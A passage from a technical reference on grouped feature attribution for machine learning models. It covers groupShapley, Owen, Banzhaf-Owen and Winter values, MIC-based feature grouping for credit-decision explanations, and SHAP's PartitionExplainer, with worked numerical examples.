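Summed attributions have the opposite weakness, because they depend on how many columns describe the same thing rather than on how many groups the analyst makes. If the group with x1 and x2 held ten copies instead of two, its summed attribution would rise from 2/3 to 10/11, while its joint attribution would stay at 1/2. The joint attribution is the better choice for one-hot columns, or for thousands of genes in established sets, because the number of columns is mostly arbitrary. But the claim that it is better is too strong for 21 distinct facts about a driver, where the groups are largely a matter of taste.

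The workshop paper describes the loss of detail as usually a strength, because it makes users look at the bigger picture. Users interested in one feature, such as gender, can put it in its own group, although this too may change the credit for the other groups.

### The shapr software

The centre distributes groupShapley in shapr, a package for the statistical language R that also has a Python version. In *shapr*, Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) present conditional Shapley values as the package's main purpose and note that almost all comparable packages compute only interventional ones. The *shapr* user guide by Jullum, Lingjærde and colleagues also lists an "independence" setting, which gives the interventional form. Users must therefore still choose between the two forms after settling on the groups.

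The guide's example predicts ozone levels, with temperature and month in one group and wind and solar radiation in the other. For the first day, the prediction of about 28.2 is an average of 43.1, minus 29.0 for temperature and month, plus 14.1 for wind and solar radiation.

Norsk Regnesentral (the centre's Norwegian name) added support for groups in version 0.2.3, according to its release notes. Version 1.0.0 could sample combinations of groups when there were too many to compute them all, and version 1.0.2, from February 2025, accepted user-defined groups for time series forecasts. The centre has since added explanations of a model's overall accuracy, which also work with groups.

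The package can also compute asymmetric Shapley values, which count only those orders of arrival in which causes come before their effects. *Asymmetric and causal Shapley value explanations* specifies that when features are grouped, the user must give the causal order for whole groups. This is hard to do when the groups are formed by meaning. Personal Information, for example, includes both income, which may well influence which car a driver buys, and distance to work, which may be influenced by owning a car.

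Jullum and colleagues call their explanations simple and intuitive, but neither of their 2021 papers tests them on users. A useful test would be to show some customers the three group attributions and others the 21 separate ones, then ask all of them what they think raised their risk. Customers who saw only the groups might well answer faster, but with as little basis as the remark about the single mother's drive to work.

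## The Owen value: sharing credit between groups and then within them

The Owen value gives every feature its own number, and the numbers in each group add up to the joint group attribution. A joint attribution alone gives the group one number without dividing it among the features, while a summed attribution depends on how many columns the group has.

Guillermo Owen proposed the Owen value in *Values of games with a priori unions* (1977). He is not the Owen of Mase, Owen and Seiler. A union is a group of players who have agreed to act together before the game starts, as members of a political party might before a vote. When the players are features, the unions are the groups in a partition of the features.

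### Fewer orders of arrival

The Shapley value averages a player's contribution over every order of arrival, while the Owen value averages only over the orders in which each group's members arrive consecutively.

Suppose a model has three yes/no features and outputs 1 only if all three are yes. The person has yes for all three, and the background data consist of a single record with no for all three. The output stays at 0 until the last feature becomes known, so that feature gets all the credit.

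| Order of arrival | Gets the credit | Allowed with groups {1,2} and {3} | Allowed with groups {1} and {2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | yes | yes |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | no | yes |
| 2, 1, 3 | 3 | yes | no |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | yes | no |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | yes | yes |

Each feature comes last in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. With groups {1,2} and {3}, four orders remain. Feature 3 comes last in two of them, and features 1 and 2 each come last in one, so the Owen values are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. With groups {1} and {2,3}, they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Moving feature 2 to the other group doubles feature 1's credit and halves feature 3's, although the model, the data and the person are the same.

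If every feature forms its own group, or if all features share one group, every order qualifies, so the Owen value equals the Shapley value.

### The two-level formula

Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, a guide to rules for dividing credit, give a formula that works without listing the orders. For a feature i in a group of s members, with m groups in all, the Owen value is

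ωᵢ = Σ_T Σ_K [ |T|! (m − |T| − 1)! / m! ] × [ |K|! (s − |K| − 1)! / s! ] × [ v(Q ∪ K ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ K) ].

Here T runs over all collections of the other groups, and Q contains every feature in the groups in T. K runs over all subsets of i's own group that leave out i. Both brackets are ordinary Shapley weights. The first is the probability that exactly the groups in T arrive before i's group, and the second is the probability that, within i's group, exactly the members of K arrive before i.

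We can also compute the Owen value in two steps. First, for each subset K of a group, we find w(K), the Shapley value K would get if it replaced its group in the game with the other groups. Then we treat w as a new game and divide w(whole group) among the members by the Shapley rule. In the example with groups {1,2} and {3}, feature 1 gets no credit when it alone replaces its group, so w({1}) = 0, and likewise w({2}) = 0. Together they get w({1,2}) = 1/2, which they split equally. Miroshnikov and colleagues show that several other values for grouped players have a similar two-step form.

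The group totals match the joint group attributions because each group's members arrive one directly after another. Their contributions add up to v after the whole group has arrived minus v before any of them arrived, which is the amount a single player in place of the group would have added. The Owen values of features 1 and 2 therefore sum to 1/2, while their Shapley values sum to 2/3.

The Owen value takes longer to calculate than groupShapley because it gives more detail, but it takes much less time than separate Shapley values. With 50 features in five groups of ten, the formula has 16 × 512 = 8,192 terms per feature.

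### The weakened axiom

The Owen value satisfies efficiency, additivity and the dummy axiom, but only a weaker form of symmetry. Two features that add the same amount to every set are guaranteed equal credit only if they belong to the same group. Similarly, two groups that add the same amount to every collection of other groups get equal totals.

These weaker conditions still make the value unique. The proof differs from the one for the Shapley value only in how it treats the simple games that assign c to teams containing every member of a set T. In these games, the groups with a member in T split c equally, and each group divides its share equally among its members in T.

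Naudot and colleagues show how far symmetry can fail, using a game in which any team with at least two of the three players has value 1. The players are interchangeable, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. With groups {1,2} and {3}, player 3 joins either first, when it adds nothing, or last, when players 1 and 2 have already reached the full value. Its Owen value is therefore zero, and players 1 and 2 get 1/2 each.

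This result matters for anyone who reads a zero as a sign that the model ignores a feature. Imagine a lender that approves applicants who meet at least two of three conditions. If an analyst groups two of the conditions, the third gets no credit, although the model treats all three alike. (A Shapley value can also be zero for a feature the model uses, but only if positive and negative contributions cancel. Here no contribution is negative.)

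### The choice inside the group

The Owen formula still needs a value function. Consider the score 2·x1 + x3 from the start of this reference, where x2 is a copy of x1 that the model doesn't use, and put x1 and x2 in one group. The interventional Owen values are 2, 0 and 1, and the conditional ones are 1, 1 and 1. Both sets match the corresponding Shapley values, so grouping doesn't reduce the disagreement about x1 and x2. The group totals are 2 and 1 with either value function because the groups are independent. Anyone who uses the Owen value to divide credit within a correlated group therefore still has to choose between the interventional and conditional value functions, whereas a joint attribution avoids that choice when the groups are independent.

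The interventional form of the Owen value again creates artificial records, because it splits one group at a time, taking some of the group's columns from one record and the rest from another. If the columns for house type form a group, some artificial houses will be both detached and a flat. These houses affect how credit is divided among the columns but not the total for house type, which depends only on whole groups.

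### Banzhaf-Owen and two-step Shapley values

Other rules also divide credit between and within groups. The Banzhaf value gives equal weight to every set of players that a player could join, instead of to every order of arrival. The Banzhaf-Owen value does this at both levels, so it replaces the two weights in the Owen formula with 1/2^(m−1) and 1/2^(s−1).

The two-step Shapley value first gives each member of a group its Shapley value in the game played by that group alone. It then subtracts what the group would earn alone from the group's joint attribution and divides the difference equally among the members.

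To compare the three rules, suppose a model has five yes/no features and outputs 1 only if features 1, 2, 3 and 5 are all yes, ignoring feature 4. The groups are {1,2,3,4} and {5}. All five features are yes for the person and no for the single background record.

| Feature | Owen | Banzhaf-Owen | Two-step Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 (each) | 1/6 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
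| Total | 1 | 7/8 | 1 |

The Banzhaf-Owen values give zero to the unused feature, but they don't add up to the prediction. The values within the first group also don't add up to the group's own value, since the group would get 1/2 as a single player under the Banzhaf rule, but its members' values add up to 3/8.

The two-step Shapley values add up correctly, both overall and within each group. But dividing the difference equally gives credit to feature 4, which the model never uses, even though the value function here is interventional.

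The two-step rule requires less computation than the Owen value. For a group of ten features among five groups, it needs 512 terms for the members and 16 for the groups, while the Owen value needs 8,192. Equal sharing may suit business partners who have agreed to pool their gains, but there is no obvious reason to apply it to features in a data table.

### Signs of an account takeover

Naudot and colleagues illustrate the Owen value with a simple classifier that predicts types of fraud from synthetic data. It uses five signals: the transaction amount, an odd hour, a location mismatch, a foreign IP address and VPN use. For account takeover, in which a criminal gets into a customer's account, they group the location mismatch, foreign IP address and VPN use because all three describe the circumstances of the login.

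They find that the grouping changes how much credit each signal gets, and that the evidence is strongest when enough of the signals are present together, so the signals interact. An invented example shows how an interaction can produce such a change. Suppose the takeover score is 0 for a transaction with none of the signals. It rises by 0.60 if an odd hour coincides with at least one login signal, and a large amount adds 0.08 regardless of the other signals. The attributions for a transaction with all five signals are as follows.

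| Signal | Shapley | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Odd hour | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Location mismatch | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Foreign IP address | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| VPN | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Large amount | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The odd hour gets the 0.60 whenever a login signal comes before it. This happens in three quarters of the orders without groups, because any one of the three signals is enough, and in half of the orders with groups. Although the login as a whole matters as much as the hour, the Shapley values rank each login signal below the amount, while the Owen values rank each one above it. A joint attribution would give 0.30 for the login but not show how the three signals contributed to it.

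Naudot and colleagues recommend separate values to find the individual signals a model is most sensitive to, the Owen value to show that several signals belong to the same kind of evidence, and a joint attribution when only the group matters. They don't claim that one rule is best, and their example couldn't show that because they built both the classifier and the data.

Their grouping also applies to only one type of fraud. For a stolen card, it might seem natural to pair the amount with the hour. A bank that followed this approach could explain two scores for the same transaction with two different partitions. Naudot and colleagues warn against directly comparing joint attributions from different partitions, and the same warning applies to Owen values.

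### Estimating the values by sampling

An exact calculation is often impossible even with groups. Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling*, give the example of 200 features in 30 groups. The groups alone have over a billion combinations, and computing the interventional value of each one requires averaging over the background data.

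Their method replaces the sum with random draws. To estimate the Owen value of one feature, it repeats these steps:

1. Put the groups in a random order, and put the members of the feature's own group in a random order.
2. Treat as known every feature in the groups that come first, and every member of its own group that comes before it.
3. Pick one background record and fill in the unknown features from it.
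4. Run the model once with the feature's background value and once with its actual value, and record the change in the output.

The estimate is the average change over K draws. It is correct on average, and its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so halving the error takes four times as many draws. The proof requires the output to have finite variance on the artificial records.

The method needs fewer model runs because it uses one background record per draw. Averaging over a background of K records for each of K sampled sets would take about K² model runs, and the error would shrink at the same rate. Earlier researchers had sampled Shapley values with one record per draw but had not proved how fast the error falls. Kotsiopoulos and colleagues prove the rate and extend the method to joint group attributions and to Owen and Banzhaf-Owen values. They estimate two-step Shapley values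 by sampling the parts of each value separately.

More draws cannot make up for a small background dataset. If the method keeps reusing the same records, the estimate approaches the value for those records, which may differ from the population value. That difference shrinks only as the number of background records grows, again inversely with the square root of that number.

The team tested the method on simulated data with 100 background records and between 512 and 16,384 draws, running each test 50 times. For the Owen value of one feature in a six-feature model, the error fell at the predicted rate. They then enlarged one group from 2 features to 14, which raised the total from 6 to 18. The absolute error hardly changed, but the relative error rose slightly because each feature's share of the credit became smaller.

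These results apply to interventional values, which the team chose because financial regulation in the United States concerns how a model uses its inputs. For conditional values, step 3 would have to draw the unknown features from their distribution conditional on the known ones.

### Who draws up the groups?

The main argument for the Owen value is that redundant features should not gain credit by being numerous. In the earlier example where one group holds ten copies of x1 and another holds only x3, the conditional Shapley value of x3 is 1/11, but its Owen value is 1/2 however many copies the first group has. In the invented fraud example, redundancy instead reduced the combined Shapley credit of the three login signals to 0.15, because they could substitute for one another. The Owen value corrects for both effects, because adding a column that repeats what a group already contains doesn't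 change the group's total.

But x3 is also a copy of x1. It gets 1/2 while each of the ten columns gets 1/20, only because it is in a separate group. If all eleven columns were in one group, each would get 1/11. The Owen value therefore handles redundancy well only if the person who chooses the partition has already found all the redundant columns.

The axioms don't determine which partition to choose, because they take the partition as given. Even the requirement that credit must not depend on the features' names holds only if one renames the features in the partition too. Three features have five possible partitions, and ten have 115,975. In the model that needs three yeses, the five partitions give feature 1 a credit of 1/4, 1/3 or 1/2.

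A defender can reply that the Shapley value also assumes a partition, with every column in its own group. This reply, like the case for merging columns, is stronger for one-hot columns than for features that were separate from the start. An auditor can check which inputs a model takes, but the partition isn't part of the model and has no effect on its predictions. The lender with three conditions could hide one of them by grouping the other two, without retraining the model or altering any data.

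Naudot and colleagues advise grouping features only when they form a real unit of meaning or operation. This rules out arbitrary groups, but it can leave several reasonable ones. For example, a driver's distance to work could belong with her job or with her use of the car. Some researchers have therefore tried to learn the groups from the data. Others have used the Winter value, which allows groups within groups, so that an explanation doesn't depend on a single partition.

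## Groups formed by mutual information for credit models

To explain loan decisions, Miroshnikov and colleagues at Discover Financial Services, an American credit card company, proposed learning the groups from the data. Their method groups features that depend on each other. This leaves little dependence between groups, so the choice of value function matters less.

### The duty to give reasons

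Two federal laws require American lenders to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. Regulation B contains the detailed rules for one of them, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) describes how lenders comply. The rules discourage giving more than four reasons and don't prescribe a method for finding them. A lender may, for example, compare the applicant with the average applicant, or with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark.

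Lenders usually give the reasons as reason codes, short phrases such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". They identify the features that hurt the applicant's score most and translate them into codes. Even with an ordinary logistic regression, lenders often group features by correlation or by logic so that the codes make more sense to the applicant.

Miroshnikov and colleagues see three problems, all discussed in earlier sections, for lenders who use Shapley values to identify the features. Interventional values change with retraining, attribution is spread thinly across dependent features, and conditional values are infeasible to estimate well. The second problem could distort the reasons given to an applicant. If a model has separate columns for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, late payment might not appear among the four reasons even though it mattered most. The researchers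 propose to address all three problems by assigning attributions to groups of dependent features.

### A measure that finds curves

To form the groups, we need a measure of how strongly two features depend on each other. The usual one, Pearson's correlation, measures only how closely their relationship follows a straight line. If young and old applicants have small debts and middle-aged applicants have large ones, the correlation between age and debt can be zero even though age predicts debt well.

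Miroshnikov and colleagues instead use the maximal information coefficient (MIC), which Reshef and colleagues developed. To compute it, we lay a grid over the scatter plot and record the share of points in each cell. The mutual information I of the grid is the number of bits that a point's column reveals about its row. MIC is the largest value that any grid can give to the ratio

I / log₂(k),

where k is the number of rows or the number of columns, whichever is smaller.

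In the example of age and debt, a grid with two rows and three columns is enough. The rows separate small debts from large ones, and the columns separate young, middle-aged and old applicants. If the column determines the row and half of the applicants have large debts, the mutual information I is 1 bit. Dividing I by log₂(2), which is also 1, gives an MIC of 1, its highest value.

MIC is 0 only if the two features are independent. It stays the same if we replace income with its logarithm or apply any other transformation that keeps or reverses the order of the values. It is also meant to give similar scores to relationships with similar amounts of noise, whatever their shape.

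### From pairs to a tree

The grouping method is a standard clustering algorithm that uses 1 − MIC as the distance between two features:

1. Compute the distance for every pair of features, and start with each feature in a cluster of its own.
2. Merge the two clusters with the smallest average distance between their members, and record that distance as the height of the merger.
3. Repeat until all features are in one cluster. The mergers form a tree with heights between 0 and 1.
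4. Choose a height and cut the tree there. Features that have merged below the cut form a group.

Miroshnikov and colleagues tested this on seven artificial features. The first was uniformly distributed, and the next three were its square, its sine and half its value, each with added noise. The fifth was independent of the others. The last two were the coordinates of points scattered around a circle. Cutting the tree at 0.7 recovered the three intended groups. A tree built from correlations and cut at the same height joined only the first feature and its half, and left the other five separate. We should expect this because the correlation is exactly zero for the square and the circle, and only about −0.2 for the sine even without noise.

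### When the two value functions agree

The central theorem is that if the groups are independent of one another, each group's joint attribution is the same in the interventional and conditional forms, whatever the model.

The proof is short. Suppose we know the applicant's values x_T for some collection T of whole groups. The conditional form averages the model's output over the features in the other groups, using their distribution among people who share the values x_T. Because the groups are independent, that distribution is the same as the one among all applicants, which the interventional form uses. Both forms therefore give

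v(T) = E[ f(x_T, X_rest) ].

A joint group attribution uses v only for collections of whole groups, so it is also the same under both forms. The same is true of other rules that use only these values, such as the Banzhaf value.

In the earlier example, the score is 2·x1 + x3, x2 is a copy of x1, and all the applicant's features equal 1. If x3 is independent of the group {x1, x2}, the group gets 2 and x3 gets 1 under both forms, as we saw with the Owen value.

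If x1 and x3 are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5, the interventional attributions are still 2 and 1. Under the conditional form, knowing that x1 is 1 raises the expected value of x3 from 0 to 0.5, so v({x1, x2}) is 2.5. Knowing that x3 is 1 raises the expected value of x1 to 0.5, so v({x3}) is 2. With all features known, the score is 3. The group contributes 2.5 if it is added first and 1 if it is added second, for an average of 1.75. x3 contributes 2 if it is added first and 0.5 if it is added second, for an average of 1.25.

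The gap between the two forms is half the correlation:

| Correlation of x1 and x3 | {x1, x2}, interventional | {x1, x2}, conditional | x3, interventional | x3, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.95 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.55 | 1 | 1.45 |

Independence between groups does not guarantee that summed interventional and conditional attributions agree. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that the sums agree if the model is also additive across the groups, and give a counterexample without additivity. Suppose the model is x2·x3, where x1 is a copy of x2, x3 is independent of both, and all three have mean zero and equal 1 for the applicant. The interventional values of x1 and x2 sum to 1/2, and x3 also gets 1/2. Under the conditional form, x3 contributes 1 unless it is added before both copies, so it gets 2/3 and the copies together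 get 1/3. Joint attributions give each group 1/2 under both forms. Owen values also agree at the group level, since their group totals equal the joint attributions.

### Hidden dependence between groups

The theorem requires more than a MIC of zero between every pair of features. Let x1 and x2 be independent coin flips, recorded as 1 or −1, and let x3 be their product. Any two of these features are independent, so every MIC is 0, and any cut below the top of the tree puts each feature in its own group. But any two features determine the third, and clustering based only on pairs can't detect this dependence. If the model outputs x3 and all three features equal 1, the interventional attributions are 0, 0 and 1, while the conditional ones are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3.

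The result also depends on who is in the background data. A lender may compare a rejected applicant with people at or slightly above the pass mark. Income and debts might be independent among all applicants but not among these people, because someone with large debts needs a high income to reach the mark. A lender that clustered its features using data from all applicants, then used this smaller group as background data, could not rely on the theorem.

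### Why group explanations are more stable

The theorem also has a consequence for retraining. To measure how much two models f and h differ, we can take the root mean square difference between their predictions for real records:

‖f − h‖ = √E[ (f(X) − h(X))² ].

Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that a feature's conditional Shapley values under the two models differ by at most this amount, using the same measure. When features are dependent, the difference between interventional values may have no such limit.

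In one of their examples, x1 and x2 are the same standard normal variable plus separate noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the model is 10·(x1 − x2). The predictions have a standard deviation of 0.14, so the model is close to one that always outputs zero. But the interventional values are 10·x1 and −10·x2, each with a standard deviation of about 10. With less noise and a larger multiplier, the predictions can be as close to zero as we like while the attributions grow without limit.

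The proof for conditional values uses additivity, which makes the difference between two models' attributions equal to the attribution of f − h. A conditional attribution is the average change in the expected output when we learn a feature, taken over the orders in which we can learn the features. The root mean square of each change can't exceed that of the output, so neither can the root mean square of their average. The same argument holds with whole groups as players. If the groups are independent, the interventional joint attributions equal the conditional ones, so the same limit applies to them.

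Two models that agree on real applicants can have different interventional values only because they disagree on artificial records, which combine features from different people. If the groups are independent and we exchange only whole groups, these records have the same distribution as real ones, so the models agree on them too. For example, the models 2·x1 + x3, x1 + x2 + x3 and 7·x1 − 5·x2 + x3 all give the group {x1, x2} an attribution of 2, although they give x1 and x2 very different individual interventional values.

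### Retraining on artificial data

Miroshnikov and colleagues tested stability on data with two nearly identical features, x1 and x2, and an independent third feature, x3. The outcome was 3·x2·x3 plus a little noise, so the true function did not use x1.

The researchers first trained two kinds of tree-based model, XGBoost and gradient boosting (GBM), on the same 25,000 records. The predictions were similar, with a root mean square difference of 0.09, but x1 was irrelevant in the XGBoost model and very important in the GBM model. The interventional values for x1 and x2 therefore differed between the models by 0.181 and 0.186, about twice as much as the predictions. After they grouped x1 with x2, the difference fell to 0.052 for the group. The paper gives 0.49 for x3, but it describes both differences as about half the difference between the predictions, so 0.49 is probably a misprint for 0.049.

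In a second experiment, they trained five XGBoost models with the same settings on datasets that differed only in the amount of noise added to x1 and x2. They compared each model's predictions and interventional values with those of the true function:

| Noise in x1 and x2 | Difference in predictions | Difference for x1 | Difference for x2 | Difference for {x1, x2} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.069 | 0.674 | 0.682 | 0.038 |
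| 0.001 | 0.062 | 0.334 | 0.336 | 0.032 |
| 0.0025 | 0.056 | 0.284 | 0.288 | 0.029 |
| 0.005 | 0.071 | 0.214 | 0.228 | 0.044 |
| 0.01 | 0.064 | 0.067 | 0.075 | 0.027 |

All five models predicted about equally well, but their Shapley values for individual features differed from the true function's by up to ten times as much as their predictions did. The model trained without noise split the attribution almost evenly between x1 and x2, while the one trained with the most noise barely used x1, like the true function. Grouping the features removed nearly all of this variation.

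Adding the separate values for x1 and x2 would also have removed most of it. In the first row, the predictions differ by 0.069 and the values for x3 by 0.036. Since all the values must add up to the prediction minus its average, the sum for x1 and x2 can differ by at most about 0.105, compared with 0.674 for x1 alone. The experiment compares joint attributions only with separate ones, not with these sums, so it gives little reason to prefer joint attribution to addition, which is easier.

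The instability is also informative, since one model did use x1 and another did not. A joint attribution hides this difference, which is harmless if x1 and x2 measure the same debt, but less so if one of them is a postcode.

### Two models of credit card default

For a test on real data, Miroshnikov and colleagues used a public dataset of credit card customers, some of whom had defaulted. They removed sex, age and marital status, which left 20 features, and trained CatBoost, another tree-based model, on 27,000 customers. Its AUC on another 3,000 customers was 0.801.

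Cutting the MIC tree at 0.49 gave 12 groups. One contained all six monthly bill amounts, three each contained the customer's repayment status for two months, and the other eight were single features. With 500 background records, grouping reduced the number of model evaluations needed for an exact calculation from about 524 million for 20 separate features to about two million.

The results illustrated how dividing credit among correlated features reduces each one's share. A lender that ranked features separately would put the customer's credit limit ahead of each of the six bill amounts, even though the bills had a larger attribution as a group. The MIC between the bill group's attribution and the model's score was roughly the average of the six bills' separate MICs, so dividing the credit had not weakened the bills' relationship with the score in the same way.

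The researchers then trained a GBM model, with an AUC of 0.795, and compared its explanations with those of the CatBoost model. They cut the tree at 0.46, 0.49, 0.62 and 0.77, which reduced the number of groups from about 15 to 6. At every cut, the two models differed less in their group attributions than in their attributions to individual features. With six groups, the total difference between the group attributions was about the same as the difference between the predictions. The instability before grouping was milder than in the artificial data, which the researchers attribute to weaker dependence between the features and to the similarity of the two models.

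Some of this convergence is automatic, because merging groups moves every explanation towards the case where all features are in one group, whether or not the groups are independent. In that case, the attribution is the prediction minus its average, so two models' attributions differ by as much as their predictions do, apart from any difference in their averages. The experiment also used only interventional values, so it tests whether group explanations are more stable, but not whether they match conditional ones.

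### Where to cut the tree

Cutting the tree higher leaves less dependence between the groups but gives a less detailed explanation. At the top of the tree, the two value functions always agree, but the applicant learns only that her score was below average.

If the groups at one height in the tree are independent, so are the larger groups at any greater height. The ideal cut is therefore the lowest one with independent groups, since a higher cut only loses detail. Miroshnikov and colleagues also define attributions for the whole tree, in which each group's value is the sum of the values of the smaller groups inside it. The interventional and conditional forms of these attributions agree everywhere above an independent cut but can differ below it.

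Real credit data may not divide into independent groups unless every feature is placed in a single group. A customer's credit limit, bills and repayments all reflect her wealth, so splitting them into separate groups will always leave some dependence between the groups. Miroshnikov and colleagues accept this and describe their attributions for the 12 groups as only crude approximations of the conditional attributions.

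The height of a cut is also a poor guide to how much the two forms still disagree. Two normal features with correlation ρ share −½·log₂(1 − ρ²) bits of information, and no grid can contain more than that. For a correlation of 0.5, MIC is therefore at most 0.21 and the distance between the features is at least 0.79. Even the highest cut in the credit experiment, at 0.77, would leave two such features in separate groups. In the score 2·x1 + x3, the attributions for {x1, x2} and x3 would then be 2 and 1 under one form and 1.75 and 1.25 under the other. At a cut of 0.49, even features with a correlation of 0.7 would stay in separate groups. The height is also an average over pairs, so one fairly strong link between two large groups has little effect on it.

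Small changes in the cut can also change the groups. Moving it from 0.46 to 0.49 in the credit data caused two more mergers. If a lender rebuilds the tree each time it retrains, a merger could cross the cut, and the new groups could change an applicant's explanation even if the model's predictions stayed the same. The stability theorem does not cover this case because it compares two models with the same groups and data.

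When dependence between groups remains, someone still has to choose a value function. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* explains that the Discover team chose the interventional form with financial regulation in mind. This is a reasonable choice, but Regulation B doesn't prescribe a method, so it doesn't exclude the conditional form. Grouping still helps an interventional method when the groups are dependent, because it limits the artificial records the method can create. Each such record takes some features from the applicant and the rest from another customer. There are about a million ways to do this with 20 separate features, but only 64 with six whole groups.

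### Evidence from a test of commercial tools

Blattner and colleagues provide some evidence from outside Discover, although they did not set out to test grouping. Their study, conducted by the American nonprofit FinRegLab with researchers at Stanford, used credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. The researchers sampled 3,000 people whom one of their models would have rejected because it put their probability of default above 10%. They used tools from five companies and four open-source tools, each of which had to identify four features that drove each rejection. The models being explained ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of features.

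The most reliable tools all used a version of SHAP and selected the four features that raised the predicted risk most. For complex models, even these tools often selected different features. Most of the differences disappeared when the researchers accounted for correlations and treated related features as a family, for example by combining 30, 60 and 90 days of mortgage arrears into "mortgage delinquency".

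Part of any such improvement is due to chance. Two tools that each picked 4 of 300 features at random would share 0.05 features on average. If they each picked 4 of 10 families at random, they would share 1.6 families on average. The finding also concerns different tools applied to the same model, whereas the Discover team compared different models using the same tool.

Other results in the study suggest why single features make poor reasons. When the researchers improved the named features separately, the predicted risk fell only slightly. But when they looked for other people with similar values on all four features, most had also been rejected. Blattner and colleagues attribute this contrast to correlation, because people who match on four features tend to have similar values on related ones. They also asked companies to find changes that could get a rejected applicant accepted within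 a year. For complex models, changing a few features was often not enough, but changing broader groups of related features could provide a plausible path to acceptance.

The study could not test how features translate into reason codes, because the credit bureau required the researchers to hide some feature names. This translation may be the hardest step for groups formed by MIC. A lender could easily write a code for six monthly bill amounts, but would find it much harder to explain a statistical cluster of bills, education and credit limit to a rejected applicant in a short phrase.

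## The SHAP library's partition explainer

PartitionExplainer, part of the open-source Python library SHAP, uses the whole partition tree, whereas Miroshnikov and colleagues had to cut their tree at some height to obtain groups. The library is named after Lundberg and Lee's method. The explainer divides the credit for a prediction between the tree's two main branches, then divides each branch's credit between its own two branches, and continues until every feature has its own share. The analyst doesn't have to choose where to cut the tree, but must supply one or accept the one the software builds.

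### Building the tree

For tabular data, the explainer uses a masker, which hides features and substitutes other values for them. SHAP's documentation describes a masker that also builds the tree by clustering the features according to a distance. The default distance is "correlation", which the developers suggest for most cases. Users can choose from about twenty others or supply their own tree.

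SciPy, a scientific computing library, computes the distance as 1 − r, where r is Pearson's correlation. The distance is 0 for a feature and its copy, 1 for two uncorrelated features, and 2 for two features with a perfect negative correlation. This last pair gets the maximum distance even though each feature can be predicted exactly from the other.

The distance 1 − r works badly for one-hot columns. The columns "smoker = yes" and "smoker = no" have a correlation of −1 and a distance of 2, while an unrelated feature has a distance of 1 from each. With three equally common house types, any two of the type columns have a correlation of −0.5 and a distance of 1.5. A garden variable that is independent of the type has a distance of 1 from each column, so the tree will join it to one of the house types before it joins any two types. Using 1 − |r| as the distance would fix this.

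Clustering also requires a rule for the distance between two clusters, called the linkage. SHAP's general clustering function uses single linkage by default, which takes the distance between the closest pair of features with one from each cluster. It also offers complete linkage, which uses the most distant pair, and average linkage. The function's default distance between features is cosine distance rather than correlation, but if the user supplies the outcome, it instead measures how much two features overlap in their information about the outcome. The default tree therefore depends on which part of the library the user calls.

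### Dividing credit down the tree

The masker fills in hidden features from background records, ignoring the values of the known features, so the value function is interventional whether or not a tree is used. By default, the masker uses at most 100 background records and takes a sample if the user provides more.

To explain one record, the software proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model with every feature hidden, and again with every feature known.
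2. Run it with only the left main branch known, and again with only the right one known.
3. Credit each branch with the average of what it adds while the other is hidden and what it adds while the other is known.
4. Do the same inside each branch, once with the other branch hidden and once with it known, and average the results.

Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, a paper about explaining image classifiers, write this as a formula. If a node T has branches T₁ and T₂, and feature i is in T₁, then

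Ωᵢ(Q, T) = ½ Ωᵢ(Q, T₁) + ½ Ωᵢ(Q ∪ T₂, T₁),

where Q holds the features already known from elsewhere in the tree. When the branch has shrunk to the single feature i, its value is v(Q ∪ {i}) − v(Q). The calculation starts with Q empty and T equal to the whole tree. Rashid and colleagues could not find the formula in any earlier publication, although SHAP already used the procedure.

### Owen value or Winter value?

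SHAP's documentation describes the results as Owen values. In the master's thesis *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Fulop (2024) objects that the Owen value has only one layer of groups, whereas the software uses groups within groups. The software computes a special case of the Winter value.

Eyal Winter defined this value in 1989 for levels structures, his term for a series of partitions in which each one subdivides the groups of the one above. A player's Winter value is its average contribution over the orders of arrival in which the members of every group, at every level, arrive consecutively. Winter used the example of trade, with free trade areas made up of countries, countries made up of states, and so on down to towns. Once one French town has arrived, all the other French towns must arrive before any German one. With a single layer of groups, the Winter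 value is the Owen value, and with no groups it is the Shapley value.

A binary tree over d features has d − 1 internal nodes. Either branch of each node can come first, so the tree allows 2^(d−1) feature orders. With four features, that is 8 of the 24 possible orders. The software uses this binary case, which is why the only weight in its formula is ½.

On SHAP's GitHub page, Fulop proposed extending the library to calculate Owen and Winter values for user-defined groups. In the library's newer example notebook, "recursive Owen values" and "Winter values" are two names for the same thing, so the arithmetic is not in dispute. But anyone who takes "Owen value" literally will expect different numbers from those the software returns.

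### One model, several trees

Suppose a model has four yes/no features and outputs 1 only if all four are yes. The person has four yeses, and the background data consist of one record with four noes. A balanced tree joins features 1 and 2, joins features 3 and 4, and then joins the two pairs. A chain joins features 1 and 2, then adds feature 3, then feature 4.

| Feature | Shapley | Owen, groups {1,2,3} and {4} | Balanced tree | Chain |
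|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

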